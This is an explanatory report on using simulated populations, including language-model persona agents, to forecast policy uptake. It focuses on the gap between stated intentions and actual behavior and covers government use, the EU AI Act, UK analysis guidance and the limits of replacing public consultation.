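# Planning policy on simulated populations when people do not do what they say

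## How does a simulated population work, and where do people's stated intentions enter it?

A simulated population is a set of artificial people or households that represents the inhabitants of a real place. Each has characteristics such as age, income and type of home, and a rule or procedure that determines what it does when circumstances change. To forecast the response to a policy, the modeler adds the policy to the model, works out how each member responds, and sums the results. Economists have used such models for decades to estimate the cost of taxes and benefits. *Large Population Models* (2025) describes their use in studying epidemics, economies and disasters. Since about 2022, some researchers have used large language models for the decision step, generating what a described person would say or do.

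Every version of a simulated population needs information about human behavior, and much of it comes from asking people. A stated intention is what a person says they will or would do, and revealed behavior is what someone observed or recorded them doing. The intention–behavior gap is the difference between the two, for one person or a whole population.

Suppose a river floods a district of 2,000 owner-occupied homes every few years, and the regional government is considering an offer to buy all of them at a fixed price and return the land to the river. It wants to know how many owners would sell. If nearly all would, it can close the roads and sewers, but if only a third would, it will own scattered empty lots and still have to protect the remaining residents. One obvious step is to survey the owners. Frimpong (2020), for example, combined homeowners' answers about hypothetical buyouts with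 data on their finances and flood risk to estimate how the price offered affects participation.

### Three ways to simulate the offer

A microsimulation applies rules or estimated probabilities to records of individual households, usually without interaction between them. The modeler might start with records of 200 households in the district and give each a weight of ten to represent 2,000. The modeler then applies the program's terms to establish who owns the home, who lives inside the flood line, and how much money each owner would keep after paying off the mortgage. These can be worked out from known facts, but the records don't contain the probability that a household of a given kind accepts. A regression on an earlier buyout might give 45% for a retired couple without a mortgage and 20% for a family that owes most of the price. If there was no earlier buyout, the probability has to come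 from another source, often a survey question. The modeler multiplies each household's weight by its probability and adds up the results to forecast how many households will accept.

An agent-based model simulates many artificial individuals who follow rules and affect one another. A household's rule might be to accept an offer for its home if the offer exceeds the value it places on staying, and to lower that value whenever a neighbor leaves. The modeler simulates the district month by month. Some households sell in the first round, the street empties, the school loses pupils, and the same rule now leads some households that refused at first to accept. de Koning (2020) built such a model, in which residents' perception of risk changes after major floods and some decide to move away. Survey data from eight flood-prone US states supplied the parameters. *Simulation of Flood-Induced Human Migration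 at the Municipal Scale* first calibrates a model of individual decisions and then adds floods under several storylines, one of which combines frequent small floods with a severe storm in the first fifteen years. Errors in the assumed acceptance rate matter more when households affect one another, because an error in the first round carries into every later round.

The rules are hard to write. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) calls this a knowledge bottleneck that limits agent-based models to areas where researchers already understand behavior well, and adds that statistical models extrapolate poorly when a policy is new. It proposes replacing the hand-written rules with a language model. For the buyout, the modeler would write a persona for each household (age, income, years in the house, past flood damage, perhaps past survey answers), give the language model the persona and the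 text of the offer, record its decision, and add up the decisions. The personas are often based on real survey respondents. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) traces this practice to Argyle and colleagues, who in 2023 gave a model the demographic backgrounds of real survey respondents and checked whether its answers reproduced the human pattern of responses.

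Some designs add other modules around the language model. *InsurAgent* (2025), which simulates individuals deciding whether to buy flood insurance, has separate modules for perception, retrieval, reasoning, action and memory. The memory module lets decisions depend on what came before. Population size was a constraint for a while. As of mid-2025, according to *Large Population Models*, work with language-model agents had covered populations of 25 to 1,000. A modeler who needed to simulate 2,000 households could instead run a few hundred personas and weight them, as in a microsimulation.

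A language-model simulation has an implicit acceptance rate, even though no one enters it directly. The rate comes from the training text, the wording of the persona and any survey data the modeler supplied. A simulated owner who replies "we would accept" is answering a survey question, and only tests against behavior can show whether such replies also match what people do.

Modelers calibrate and validate all three kinds of simulation. Calibration means adjusting a model until its output fits data already in hand. If 34% of the owners in a similar district sold after a flood ten years ago, the modeler can tune the acceptance probabilities until the model also gives 34%. Validation means testing the model against data that nobody used to build or adjust it, such as sales in another district.

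### From answers to uptake

Any forecast that starts from stated intentions contains the following arithmetic, openly or otherwise:

U = S·c + (1 − S)·d

Uptake, U, is the share of eligible households that sell. It equals S × c + (1 − S) × d, where S is the share that say yes in the survey, c (the conversion rate) is the share of those households that then sell, and d is the share of the remaining households that sell anyway. Suppose there are 2,000 eligible households, 60% say yes, half of those sell, and 10% of the others also sell. Then U = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%, or 680 homes. If c is 80% instead, U = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%, or 1,040 homes. The survey result is the same in both cases, and the 360 extra homes come from the change in c, which no one has measured.

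A better survey does little to reduce this uncertainty. Each additional percentage point of S raises U by c − d points, or 0.4 points in the first case. A sample of about 1,000 people has a sampling error of up to three points on S, which can move the forecast by about 1.2 points, but the forecast differs by 18 points depending on whether c is 50% or 80%.

Calibration can hide the same problem. Suppose that in the earlier district 60% had said yes and 34% sold. A model with c = 50% and d = 10% fits that record exactly, and so does one with c = 40% and d = 25%. If the government then raises the price until 80% say yes, the first model forecasts that 42% will sell and the second 37%, a difference of 100 homes. The old total gives no reason to prefer either model, so the modeler would have to link individual answers to individual sales, or try both models on a district with a different S.

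In 1990 the economist Charles Manski worked out how tightly S alone can bound U in the best case, where people know their own chances and say yes if the chance is at least one half and no otherwise. Then c cannot be below 50% and d cannot be above 50%, so U lies between S/2 and (1 + S)/2. If S is 60%, U can be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Manski advised asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, treat his work as the forerunner of their own.

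### Why people do not do what they said

Much of the psychological research on intentions builds on the theory of planned behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. *Combining motivational and volitional approaches to reducing excessive alcohol consumption in pre-drinkers* lists three things that shape an intention in this theory: the person's attitude to the behavior, the social influence they perceive (the "subjective norm"), and how far they think they are able to do it ("perceived behavioral control"). Intention then leads to behavior to the extent that the person really has control. An older couple may think selling their house is wise, hear the same from their children, believe they can manage the move, and say in good faith that they intend to sell. They may still be unable to move because no bank will lend them the extra money they need for another house.

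This kind of failure is common in housing. *Do households prefer to move up or down the urban hierarchy* (van Leeuwen and Venhorst, 2021) used stated wishes to study Dutch households after the 2008 financial crisis, because recorded moves show only the wishes that succeeded. It cites earlier research in which older households, and those with more ties to a place, were more likely to abandon a planned move. Control also varies with money. *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, a review by Sheeran and Webb (2016), reports that socioeconomic status appears to affect how closely behavior follows intention, and that people carry out intentions more often when the behavior is easier. A single value of c for the whole district is therefore probably wrong, and a model that uses one will misjudge both how many homes sell and which streets empty.

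People often fail to act on their intentions because they delay or forget. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after five seconds, and 24% did when their attention was divided. People also procrastinate, miss short windows and deadlines, or fail to take the preparatory steps. In a buyout, a household has to get an appraisal, prove ownership, find a new home and meet a closing date. If a sale takes five steps and 90% of those remaining complete each one, only 59% of willing households will complete the sale.

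The outcome for the rest depends on the default, which is what happens to a person who does nothing. In a voluntary buyout the default is to stay, so every forgotten form counts as a refusal. A program that enrolled owners unless they objected would instead count those who forgot to respond as participants. People also do nothing out of preference. Van Leeuwen and Venhorst note that people put a high value on the status quo in decisions that they make rarely and take seriously, such as migration.

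New information can also change what people do, without anyone having made a mistake. Van Leeuwen and Venhorst, following Manski, note that even a perfectly rational person may act differently from an earlier intention if something relevant has changed since. Interest rates might rise, a daughter might take a job nearby, or the river might flood again the month after the survey. When the news affects only one household, the resulting errors average out over 2,000 households. A flood or a jump in interest rates affects all of them at once, so the errors it causes do not cancel.

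Asking a hypothetical question also distorts the answer. Economists call the difference between hypothetical choices and more realistic ones hypothetical bias, and *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) collects the explanations for it. The usual one is that respondents are no better or worse off whatever they reply, so they have little reason to consult their budget or think hard. They may also doubt that the survey will influence any policy. Some respondents answer strategically. Drivers who oppose a toll road may pick the free route in every hypothetical choice, and by the same logic a homeowner who suspects that the survey will set the price has a reason to turn down a low offer they would actually accept. Respondents may also want to look good, which inflates support for things with a moral side, such as conservation.

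These pressures do not all bias answers in the same direction. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people paid more to avoid eating an unpleasant food than they had said they would. The proposed explanation is the "hot-cold empathy gap", in which people who are calm fail to imagine how they will feel when agitated. Studies of commuters find that drivers also understate in surveys what they will pay to escape traffic. Floods are aversive too, so owners interviewed in a dry summer may understate their readiness to leave, and a planner cannot simply adjust every survey estimate downward.

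### How large the gap is

Psychologists have usually measured the gap between intentions and later behavior with a correlation. Sheeran and Webb report an average of 0.53, from a synthesis of ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies. That is large for the field but leaves about 72% of the variation in behavior unexplained. For exercise alone, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) reports a weaker correlation of 0.41, from 92 studies with 47,548 participants.

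The correlation between intention and action is the wrong statistic for a planner because it measures whether people with stronger intentions act more than people with weaker ones. If everybody exercised exactly half as much as they intended, the correlation would be perfect, but a forecast based on their intentions would be double the actual amount.

Counting people is more useful, and *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers do it. They sort respondents by whether they intended to act and whether they did, then calculate the share of intenders who did not act, which is 1 − c. One meta-analysis of physical activity found that this share was 46%. A review of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, cited by Prestwich et al. (2015), found a median of 47%, and the median share of non-intenders who did act was 7%. These medians correspond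 to c = 53% and d = 7%. If 60% of people intend to act (S = 60%), uptake is about 35%.

A more recent example shows how much d matters. In a survey of 1,670 students, *From Intention to Enactment* (2026) found that 35% of those who intended to be regularly active were not. Students who were active without intending to be made up only 8% of the whole sample but a quarter of the non-intenders, so d is 25%. The students reported their intentions and current activity in the same study and were not followed up. People like to appear consistent, so the true c may well be lower.

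A government considering a higher offer or a campaign wants to know whether changing people's intentions changes their behavior. Experiments can establish this, unlike correlations or head counts. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a control group or to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36, a little over half as much. For physical activity, a later meta-analysis reported in McDermott (2016) found rises of 0.45 and 0.15, so behavior changed a third as much. In the uptake formula, too, behavior changes less than intentions. If c and d stay fixed, a rise in S adds only c − d times as much to U. With c = 53% and d = 7%, a campaign that raises stated willingness by 20 points adds about 9 points of sales.

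Most of this evidence concerns health habits, which people can start or stop on any day. Economists have studied the gap in one-off decisions about money, where it usually appears as a difference in price. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that compared what people said they would pay for a product with what they paid when the payment was binding. Stated amounts were 21% higher on average, and the excess grew with the value of the product. Other summaries give larger figures. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* cites one, by Foster and Burrows, with a median excess of as much as 39%. Across the meta-analyses that Haghani and colleagues list, the ratio of stated to actual payments ranges from 1.2 to 3.13.

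The Haghani review's most relevant finding for simulations comes from 57 articles on choice experiments, where respondents pick among options that differ in price and other features. The trade-offs between features were often much the same in hypothetical and real settings, but the share of people who opted in at all often differed. So a survey may correctly estimate how much extra money would make up for a longer commute from the new house, and still be badly wrong about how many families will move. Health studies often found negligible bias, while consumer and transport studies mostly found a lot.

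A buyout, though, asks owners what they would accept rather than what they would pay, and there is less evidence of bias in answers to that question. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, reviewed 86 comparisons from 21 studies and found that most had no hypothetical bias or less of it than studies of willingness to pay. They then ran a field experiment in which real and hypothetical asking prices for a container of honey did not differ significantly. A family home is worth much more, is usually the owner's largest asset, and may be where someone grew up, so I would not rely on this result for a relocation program. Haghani and colleagues also discuss a study of cash transfers for public hygiene in Africa, in which actual take-up showed that respondents had understated the payment they would need.

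### Correcting stated intentions

Some remedies are used before people answer. The most common in choice experiments is "cheap talk", a script that warns respondents about hypothetical bias and asks them to answer as if the choice were real. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in the second part of their review, sort the remedies into ten families and find that they help overall but fail in a fair number of cases. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, reach a similar conclusion about cheap talk from 131 studies. A modeler who receives a finished survey can only work with the answers, and there are three usual ways to do that.

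In certainty weighting, researchers ask respondents how sure they are of their answer and count only the confident yeses. In an early test, hypothetical donations clearly exceeded real ones, but not among people who were very certain of their answer. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found in a meta-analysis that the method works better than cheap talk and can remove the bias completely, or overcorrect it. If 60% say yes, but only 35% are at least eight out of ten sure and 20% are at least nine out of ten sure, the forecast is 35% or 20% depending on the cutoff. Only data on real decisions can justify that choice, so the cutoff is effectively a conversion rate.

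Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, find that strong intentions are more stable and predict behavior better. Sheeran and Webb judge stability over time a better guide to behavior than certainty. Asking the same owners the buyout question twice, some months apart, might therefore tell a forecaster more than asking them once how sure they are.

Joint estimation fits one model to stated and revealed choices together. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) is a small worked example, with 100 people whose actual trips the researchers knew from GPS and who also answered hypothetical questions about how they would travel. Each option gets a score V, which depends on cost, travel time, walking and distance. The weights on these features are the same for both kinds of data, but the score behind a stated choice is multiplied by a scale factor μ:

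V(stated) = μ · V(revealed)

A value of μ below 1 means that the stated answers are noisier. In a simple yes-or-no version, a score of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of choosing the option, but with μ = 0.5 the same preferences produce only 73% in the survey. Estimating μ lets the modeler undo this shrinkage, but not a general tendency to say yes, which is part of each option's constant, the part of its score that doesn't depend on its features. In the Canadian model, e-scooters and shared electric bikes appeared only in the hypothetical scenarios, not in the actual trips used to test the joint models, so their constants rest on stated answers alone. The same is true of the buyout.

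Méango and colleagues use people's stated intentions to sort them into types rather than to forecast what they will do. A job-seeker who reports a 90% chance of taking any job differs from one who reports 90% at a high wage and 10% otherwise, even if both exaggerate. The researchers group people by their pattern of stated probabilities, observe what members of each group did when they faced a given situation, and average the results, weighting each group by its share of the population. The method assumes only that the same personal traits drive both the answers and the actions, and that the answers reveal those traits.

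One test of the method used American survey data about health and work. People's stated expectations implied that poor health would raise the probability of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect in actual choices was smaller, and the combined estimate came close to the actual effect. If the survey and the behavior data come from different people who can't be matched, the method gives a range instead of a single figure.

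The simplest correction is to take c and d from an earlier case and put them into the formula. With S = 60%, the medians from the health review give 35%, and the student survey, with c of about 65% and d of 25%, gives 49%. Neither source is about selling a house, and conversion rates from surveys of would-be migrants would be a closer match.

All of these corrections assume that the relation between saying and doing carries over from the case that supplied the data to the new one. It may not if, for example, the earlier owners had three years to decide and the new ones have six months, or if the earlier owners could buy cheap houses in the next town. The policy can also change the conversion rate, since a caseworker who fills in the forms for each family raises c without changing S. Even the approach of Méango and colleagues needs data on some people who actually faced the situation in question,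 and there are none for an offer that no government has yet made. The forecaster can still run the simulation over a range of conversion rates. With S = 60% and d = 10%, varying c from 30% to 80% gives an uptake between 22% and 52%, or between 440 and 1,040 homes.

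## What are governments using simulated populations for, and under what rules?

Governments use some results from microsimulations and agent-based models directly in their budgets and emergency plans. Language-model agents are at a much earlier stage. In the two best-documented cases, a government team in Singapore is trying them out on draft announcements, and a university used them to revise its plan for evacuating a stadium.

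### Models that already feed decisions

Tax offices and pension planners regularly use microsimulation. The European Commission's EUROMOD model applies each member state's tax and benefit rules to survey records of households. An official can raise child benefit in the model and see the cost and which families gain. The standard calculation assumes that nobody changes their behavior, so it needs no conversion rate between what people say and what they do. The US Congressional Budget Office has to model changes over people's lives to project the finances of Social Security, the federal pension program. Its long-term model simulates work, marriage, retirement and death for a sample of people, and the office can estimate most of these steps from records of what people did in the past.

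Epidemic models can affect decisions abruptly. In spring 2020, modeling of COVID-19 helped bring about the United Kingdom's first lockdown. Evacuation-time studies estimate how long a threatened area takes to empty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear power plant operators to produce them for the surrounding zone of about ten miles and to update them after each census. Officials can use the estimates to decide whether to tell people to leave or stay indoors.

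Some of these models are much easier to check than others. A treasury can compare its forecast of tax receipts with the actual receipts a year later. Most nuclear plants never have an evacuation, so the assumptions about who leaves, and when, may never be tested against a real one. The same difficulty shaped what emergency planners at a university were willing to do with language-model agents.

### An evacuation plan at one university

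In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025), computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, describe their work with a university's emergency preparedness team from May 2024 to August 2025. The university decides how to run its own events, but it is not a state and has no authority over a town or its residents.

Five members of the team took part, including the directors of disaster recovery and social media. They normally started from the previous year's plan, improved it through discussion, and afterwards wrote an "after-action report" on what had worked and failed. They knew about agent-based evacuation models but had never adopted one, because they doubted the models captured the details of their campus. They agreed to explore the new kind but did not promise to act on the results.

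The researchers first simulated how rumors spread. They had 100 language-model agents play students who receive a lockdown announcement and discuss it online, to see how misreadings spread. The team thought the problem was important but doubted that the simulation could help, because nobody could check it against a real emergency, when much of the discussion happens in private channels or among people overseas, where the university cannot see it.

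So the two groups looked for an event they could watch, and chose commencement, the yearly graduation ceremony in the stadium. The researchers put 500 agents into a simplified stadium. The team listed what was missing: aisles and bottlenecks, people with disabilities, volunteer coordinators, and the wording of a realistic announcement. The researchers added these and raised the number of agents to 3,000. After seeing that version in late April 2025, the team stopped asking whether to believe the model and started discussing where to put volunteers. In the replay, students headed for distant exits and collided on the interior routes, so the crowd jammed well before it reached the gates. The team used recordings of the simulation to train coordinators for the 2025 ceremony.

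In May the researchers watched the real ceremony, which passed without an emergency, and found that their simulation had left out family and friends, who made up more than half the crowd. The worst congestion formed where students went to find them. The final version had nearly 13,000 agents, matching the size of the real event, divided into students, relatives and coordinators. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose each agent's destination and wrote its messages, based on the agent's persona, the official announcements, its group chat and the crowd nearby. Programmed rules then moved the agents through the aisles. In June three members of the team judged that the simulated crowd left a routine ceremony much as real crowds do, and in the same 20 minutes.

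The researchers then simulated severe weather and a bomb threat, and measured how long 80% of the agents took to get out. Repositioning the coordinators, one of the team's first ideas, made little difference. Opening an unused exit at the northwest corner cut the time in severe weather by 23%, and also helped in the bomb scenario unless the threat was near that exit. A team member then suggested a gate behind the stage, but the team dropped the idea because it did worse than the northwest exit in the simulation.

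The university changed its standard procedures in August 2025. It now trains coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is confined to one place, and it uses different evacuation procedures for different types of emergency. The northwest exit went to a formal feasibility review, as infrastructure changes do. The local police take command in a bomb threat, which limits how far the team can apply its own changes.

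Li and colleagues used a simulation only where they could compare its output with something they already knew, a condition they call a "validation filter". Once the simulation of the routine ceremony looked right, the team was willing to consider emergencies that nobody had observed. However, much of the checking was calibration, because the team added families to the model after seeing the May 2025 ceremony and then compared the new version with that same ceremony. The team's memory of earlier years was a more independent check, but an imprecise one. Comparing the model with the 2026 ceremony would be a proper validation, provided that nobody adjusted the model to fit that ceremony first.

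Applying the findings from a routine exit to an emergency is harder to justify, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed people under threat or tested whether the new procedures make anyone safer. The stadium's aisles are the same in both situations, so the result about the northwest exit, which is near where students and families jam together, is probably among the sounder ones. Results that depend on how frightened people interpret an announcement are less secure. An ordinary agent-based model with the same stadium and families might have identified the same exit. The researchers leave that comparison to future work, so their study doesn't establish how much the language model contributed.

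They expect the approach to suit cases where officials can watch a recurring baseline, control the measures they are testing, and discuss the outcome in operational terms. Their examples include hospital bed planning and recurring transit disruptions, but they doubt it would suit long-term climate adaptation. The river buyout would be a difficult case too, because the regional government sets the price and can count the sales but has no yearly buyout to use as a baseline.

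### Trying out announcements in Singapore

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has built a tool called Echo for the less consequential job of testing draft announcements. An official pastes in a draft, and personas representing different kinds of Singaporean respond to it. The personas are based on transcripts of real focus groups, so their reactions trace back to opinions that people have expressed. Echo also reviews images. GovTech's *Before It Goes Public* (September 2026) gives the example of a British poster from January 2021 that urged people to stay home. It showed women cleaning and teaching children while the only man sat on the sofa, and the British government withdrew it within days.

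GovTech tested Echo on a sample Budget announcement of an extra S$2 billion over three years to help employers raise the pay of lower-wage workers. A small-business-owner persona objected to the cost, the regulatory burden and the shortage of manpower, all of which employers had raised in earlier focus groups. A "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change structurally when the three years of funding ended. Clearer wording might address the business owner's objections, but the question about structural change concerns the policy itself, and an official may have to refer it to whoever is responsible for the policy.

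The agency warns officials that the personas "generate hypotheses, not conclusions" and do not represent public opinion. It wants them to make focus groups sharper, not fewer. That limit is sensible because a persona built from transcripts is best at repeating objections that somebody has already made, while a new policy can provoke new objections that people in a focus group can raise. Errors also do little harm. If Echo produces a complaint that no real person shares, the official wastes an afternoon, and if it misses a real complaint, the focus group may still catch it. GovTech could measure how much the tool adds by running a draft through Echo before a focus group and counting how many of the group's objections the personas had already raised.

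Echo does not forecast uptake. Nobody asks the simulated employer whether it would raise wages under the scheme, so the tool does not need to predict actions from answers.

### How much else is on record

Public bodies and their named partners have published few accounts as specific as these two. In 2025, Li and colleagues knew of no policymakers who had made language-model simulations part of their practice. eWeek's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that governments are increasingly using AI to predict how communities will react to policies, but names no government that does so. *Synthetic Research is Happening*, by The PSC, a British consultancy that builds personas for public services, describes many products but no public body that has used one.

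British officials' suppliers include Electric Twin, co-founded by Ben Warner, who advised Boris Johnson on data during the pandemic. Its models imitate how a population would respond to a question or scenario. The company says they are 96% accurate and 100,000 times as fast as a traditional survey. In Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, a 2026 interview, Warner suggests that the energy department could use such models to explore policy ideas and their side effects. He also describes how hard it is to sell to the government through its procurement system. The 96% figure is for responses, so it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how many people will do what they say.

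The government has gone further with a tool for handling what real people write. Consult, developed by its AI incubator, has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, according to Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping*. The government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. Departments that use Consult still have to ask the public, so it raises fewer questions about who is being represented than a simulated population does.

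### Does the EU's AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists areas of use that can put a system in that class, including migration, asylum and border control. Point 7(b) covers systems that assess a risk posed by a person who wants to enter a member state or has already entered. It is unclear whether this includes a forecast of how many people a drought will push across a border, since the forecast is about a population rather than an individual.

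The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page of worked examples, places systems that detect trends or anticipate flows outside point 7(b), as long as nobody can identify an individual from the aggregated data. The rule does apply when an authority uses the same statistics on named people. For example, if one system calculates how often travelers on a given route overstay, and a second program uses those rates to flag individual travelers for extra checks, the Commission considers the combination high-risk, even if the second program is a simple set of rules with no AI.

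Point 7(b) leaves out a lot, as the Commission's health example shows. A system may use the country of origin and the route to flag an incoming group as a health risk, and the authorities may then test or quarantine everyone on the flight. This falls outside point 7(b) because every passenger gets the same treatment, but it would be covered if the system selected particular passengers. A migration forecast that leads a government to build too few reception places can also harm thousands of people without being high-risk under this entry. Data protection law still applies if the inputs are personal data, such as records of identifiable households used to build personas.

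Annex III also lists systems intended to influence elections or voting, but it exempts tools whose output voters never encounter, such as those that help organize a campaign. A party that tests slogans on simulated voters and shows the results only to its own staff would probably be exempt.

These rules are not final. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the obligations for Annex III systems, originally due on 2 August 2026, will now start on 2 December 2027. The Act as a whole takes full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

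### British rules for government analysis

The UK Government Analysis Function's guidance, *The AQuA Book* (2025), covers all analysis that informs government decisions, from spreadsheets to AI models, including forecasts that don't concern individuals. The government first issued the book in 2015, after a review of modeling by Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior official.

The book's firmest requirement is that somebody other than the analyst check every piece of analysis, however small. The analysis needs more checking when an error would have serious consequences, the method is complex or new, or the decision relies heavily on the result. The book groups AI with "black box" models, whose inner workings are hard to see or explain, and asks for the same structured risk assessment for both. A department that hires a contractor remains accountable for meeting these standards,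 so a regional office that bought a simulation of its residents could not leave the checking to the company that sold it.

The book uses "validation" more broadly than modelers do, to mean any check that an analysis suits its purpose. Analysts should also keep an assumptions log, which records each assumption, how reliable it is, how much it affects the result and who approved it. For the river buyout, the log would record where the 50% conversion rate came from, how much a different rate would change the forecast, and which official accepted it. With language-model agents the rate is implicit, so an analyst would have to work it out before logging it. This would be useful because it makes someone responsible for a number that otherwise goes unnoticed.

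Results are also harder to reproduce with a language model. Under the book's guidance, repeated runs should give the expected results, though methods may include a random element. The same persona may accept an offer in one run and refuse it in the next, and a supplier may replace the underlying model between the draft plan and the final one. An analyst can deal with the randomness by running each persona many times and reporting the spread, but needs to check the results again if the model changes.

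The guidance is weakest on effects on the public. The book uses "shall" for a requirement, "should" for advice that an office must follow or explain why it hasn't, and "may" for something merely worth doing. It says only that analysis with a significant effect on the public "may require more assurance". It also advises against tolerating a high risk of error, but treats that as a business risk, which includes financial, legal and reputational damage. A department could satisfy most of this guidance without comparing its simulated residents with what real residents did. Independent checks also miss errors. The Department for Education's quality assurance did not catch an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25, and the department then commissioned and published an outside review.

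### What pollsters allow

Polling firms have a commercial reason to care whether the public can tell a simulated answer from a real one. In 2026, Gallup began research with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers. Marlar and Ritter state in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that Gallup will not use simulated responses in its published population estimates or in place of real interviews in its tracking research, and will never present them as human responses.

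The agents are built from in-depth interviews that began in fall 2025 with about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel, a sample of Americans drawn at random. A language model receives a person's interview and survey answers and predicts how that person would answer a new question. On the questions tested so far, the overall distribution of the agents' answers was close enough to the human one for Gallup to continue, particularly on topics similar to those covered in the interviews.

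Gallup sees possible uses in testing questionnaires, modeling hard-to-reach groups, and gauging reactions to something new before paying for a full study. It is still measuring how far accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics, how well the agents reproduce differences between demographic groups, and how quickly they go out of date. All three would matter to a government testing a new policy. An offer to buy out a whole district is far from anything an earlier interview covered, and a flood could make last year's interviews obsolete.

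*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, proposes a common test. Testers describe a group to a language model by traits such as region, age and religion, and add how the group answered some earlier questions, for instance that 70% of young urban American women found emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable. The model then predicts the full spread of the group's answers to a question it has not seen, such as one about bonds with AI chatbots, and the testers compare the prediction with the real answers. They also check whether the model improves when given more information about a group, and whether it does equally well for all groups.

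Predicting the spread of answers is a stricter test than predicting the most common one. If 55% of a district's owners favor a buyout and 45% oppose it, a model that makes every simulated owner favor it gets the majority right but misses the 45% who oppose it. But the answers in the test come from the organization's own large surveys about AI, so a good score shows that a model can predict opinions, not how often people act on them. eWeek also points out that there is no agreed standard for how representative a simulated population must be.

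### Can simulation replace consultation?

The main argument for simulating a consultation is that it saves time. GovTech notes that recruiting focus groups, holding them and turning the findings into a new draft can take months, which limits how many versions an agency can test. Warner recalls working on a green industry plan in the prime minister's office without survey data on many of the questions, because there was never time to collect any. In a simulation, officials can try ten versions of an offer in a day and change course before publicly committing to one. Warner adds that the Treasury cannot test its policies openly because they move markets. An internal simulation would avoid that problem unless the results leaked.

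However, the law often requires officials to hear from actual people. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, federal agencies must generally publish proposed rules and let interested persons comment before adopting them. English courts apply the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case about schools in the London borough of Brent. Under these principles, a public body that consults must do so while its plans can still change, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them enough time, and consider the responses conscientiously. A simulated resident has no interest at stake and no use for reasons or time, so simulated comments seem unlikely to meet either standard.

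Neither rule stops officials from running a simulation before they consult. American agencies that rely on a simulation as evidence for a regulation should expect to disclose it, since courts have often required them to publish the technical basis of a proposal. An early simulation could be a problem under the Gunning principles if it made officials so sure of the public's reaction that they stopped treating the plan as open to change.

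eWeek's objection would hold even for a perfectly accurate simulation. In many decisions, it argues, legitimacy comes from giving a voice to the people most affected, and a statistically exact copy of their views does not do that. The article wants communities to be able to see, contest and correct how a model represents them. It worries less about one bad forecast than about drift, in which officials under budget pressure use the simulation a little more each year because it is convenient, until they stop asking anyone.

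The argument is strong because consultation does more than collect opinions. At a public meeting in the flood district, one owner might point out that the school there is also the evacuation shelter for the next town, a fact the personas lack because no survey recorded it. Other owners might organize, hire a lawyer and negotiate a better price. Officials have to answer them, and some owners may accept a decision they dislike because they had a chance to oppose it. Predicting in a simulation that 40% will object gives those people no influence over the outcome.

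Defenders of simulation can fairly point out that real consultations are often unrepresentative, because the people who respond tend to have the most time or the strongest feelings. A simulation might show officials which groups they have not heard from. Officials would then do better to consult those groups than to simulate them, because the model is likely to be weakest there. The PSC, which sells simulated personas, sees some of the greatest potential and the greatest risk in using them for small or hard-to-reach groups.

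Evidence from surveys supports the worry. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, compared simulated respondents with human ones in September 2026. Smith (2026) concludes in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the simulated surveys estimated the public mood poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In a companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Smith adds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. An official who used them to stand in for a missing neighborhood could therefore get a distorted picture of it, with no residents present to correct it.

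## How well do migration intentions predict who moves?

Migration intentions are easier to check than most intentions because a change of address leaves a record. Australia's Household, Income and Labour Dynamics survey (HILDA) asks the same people every year how likely they are to move in the next twelve months, so researchers can check a year later whether they did. Perales and Bernard (2022), in *Continuity or change?*, used the survey to study how the start of the COVID-19 pandemic affected moves within Australia. They counted respondents as expecting to move if they answered "likely" or "very likely" on a five-point scale.

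In 2020, 7.3% of the sample had expected to move but stayed, 6.7% had moved without expecting to, and 80.1% had neither expected to move nor moved. The remaining 5.9% must have moved as they expected.

| Share of the sample, 2020 | Moved | Did not move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to move | 5.9% | 7.3% | 13.2% |
| Did not expect to move | 6.7% | 80.1% | 86.8% |
| Total | 12.6% | 87.4% | 100% |

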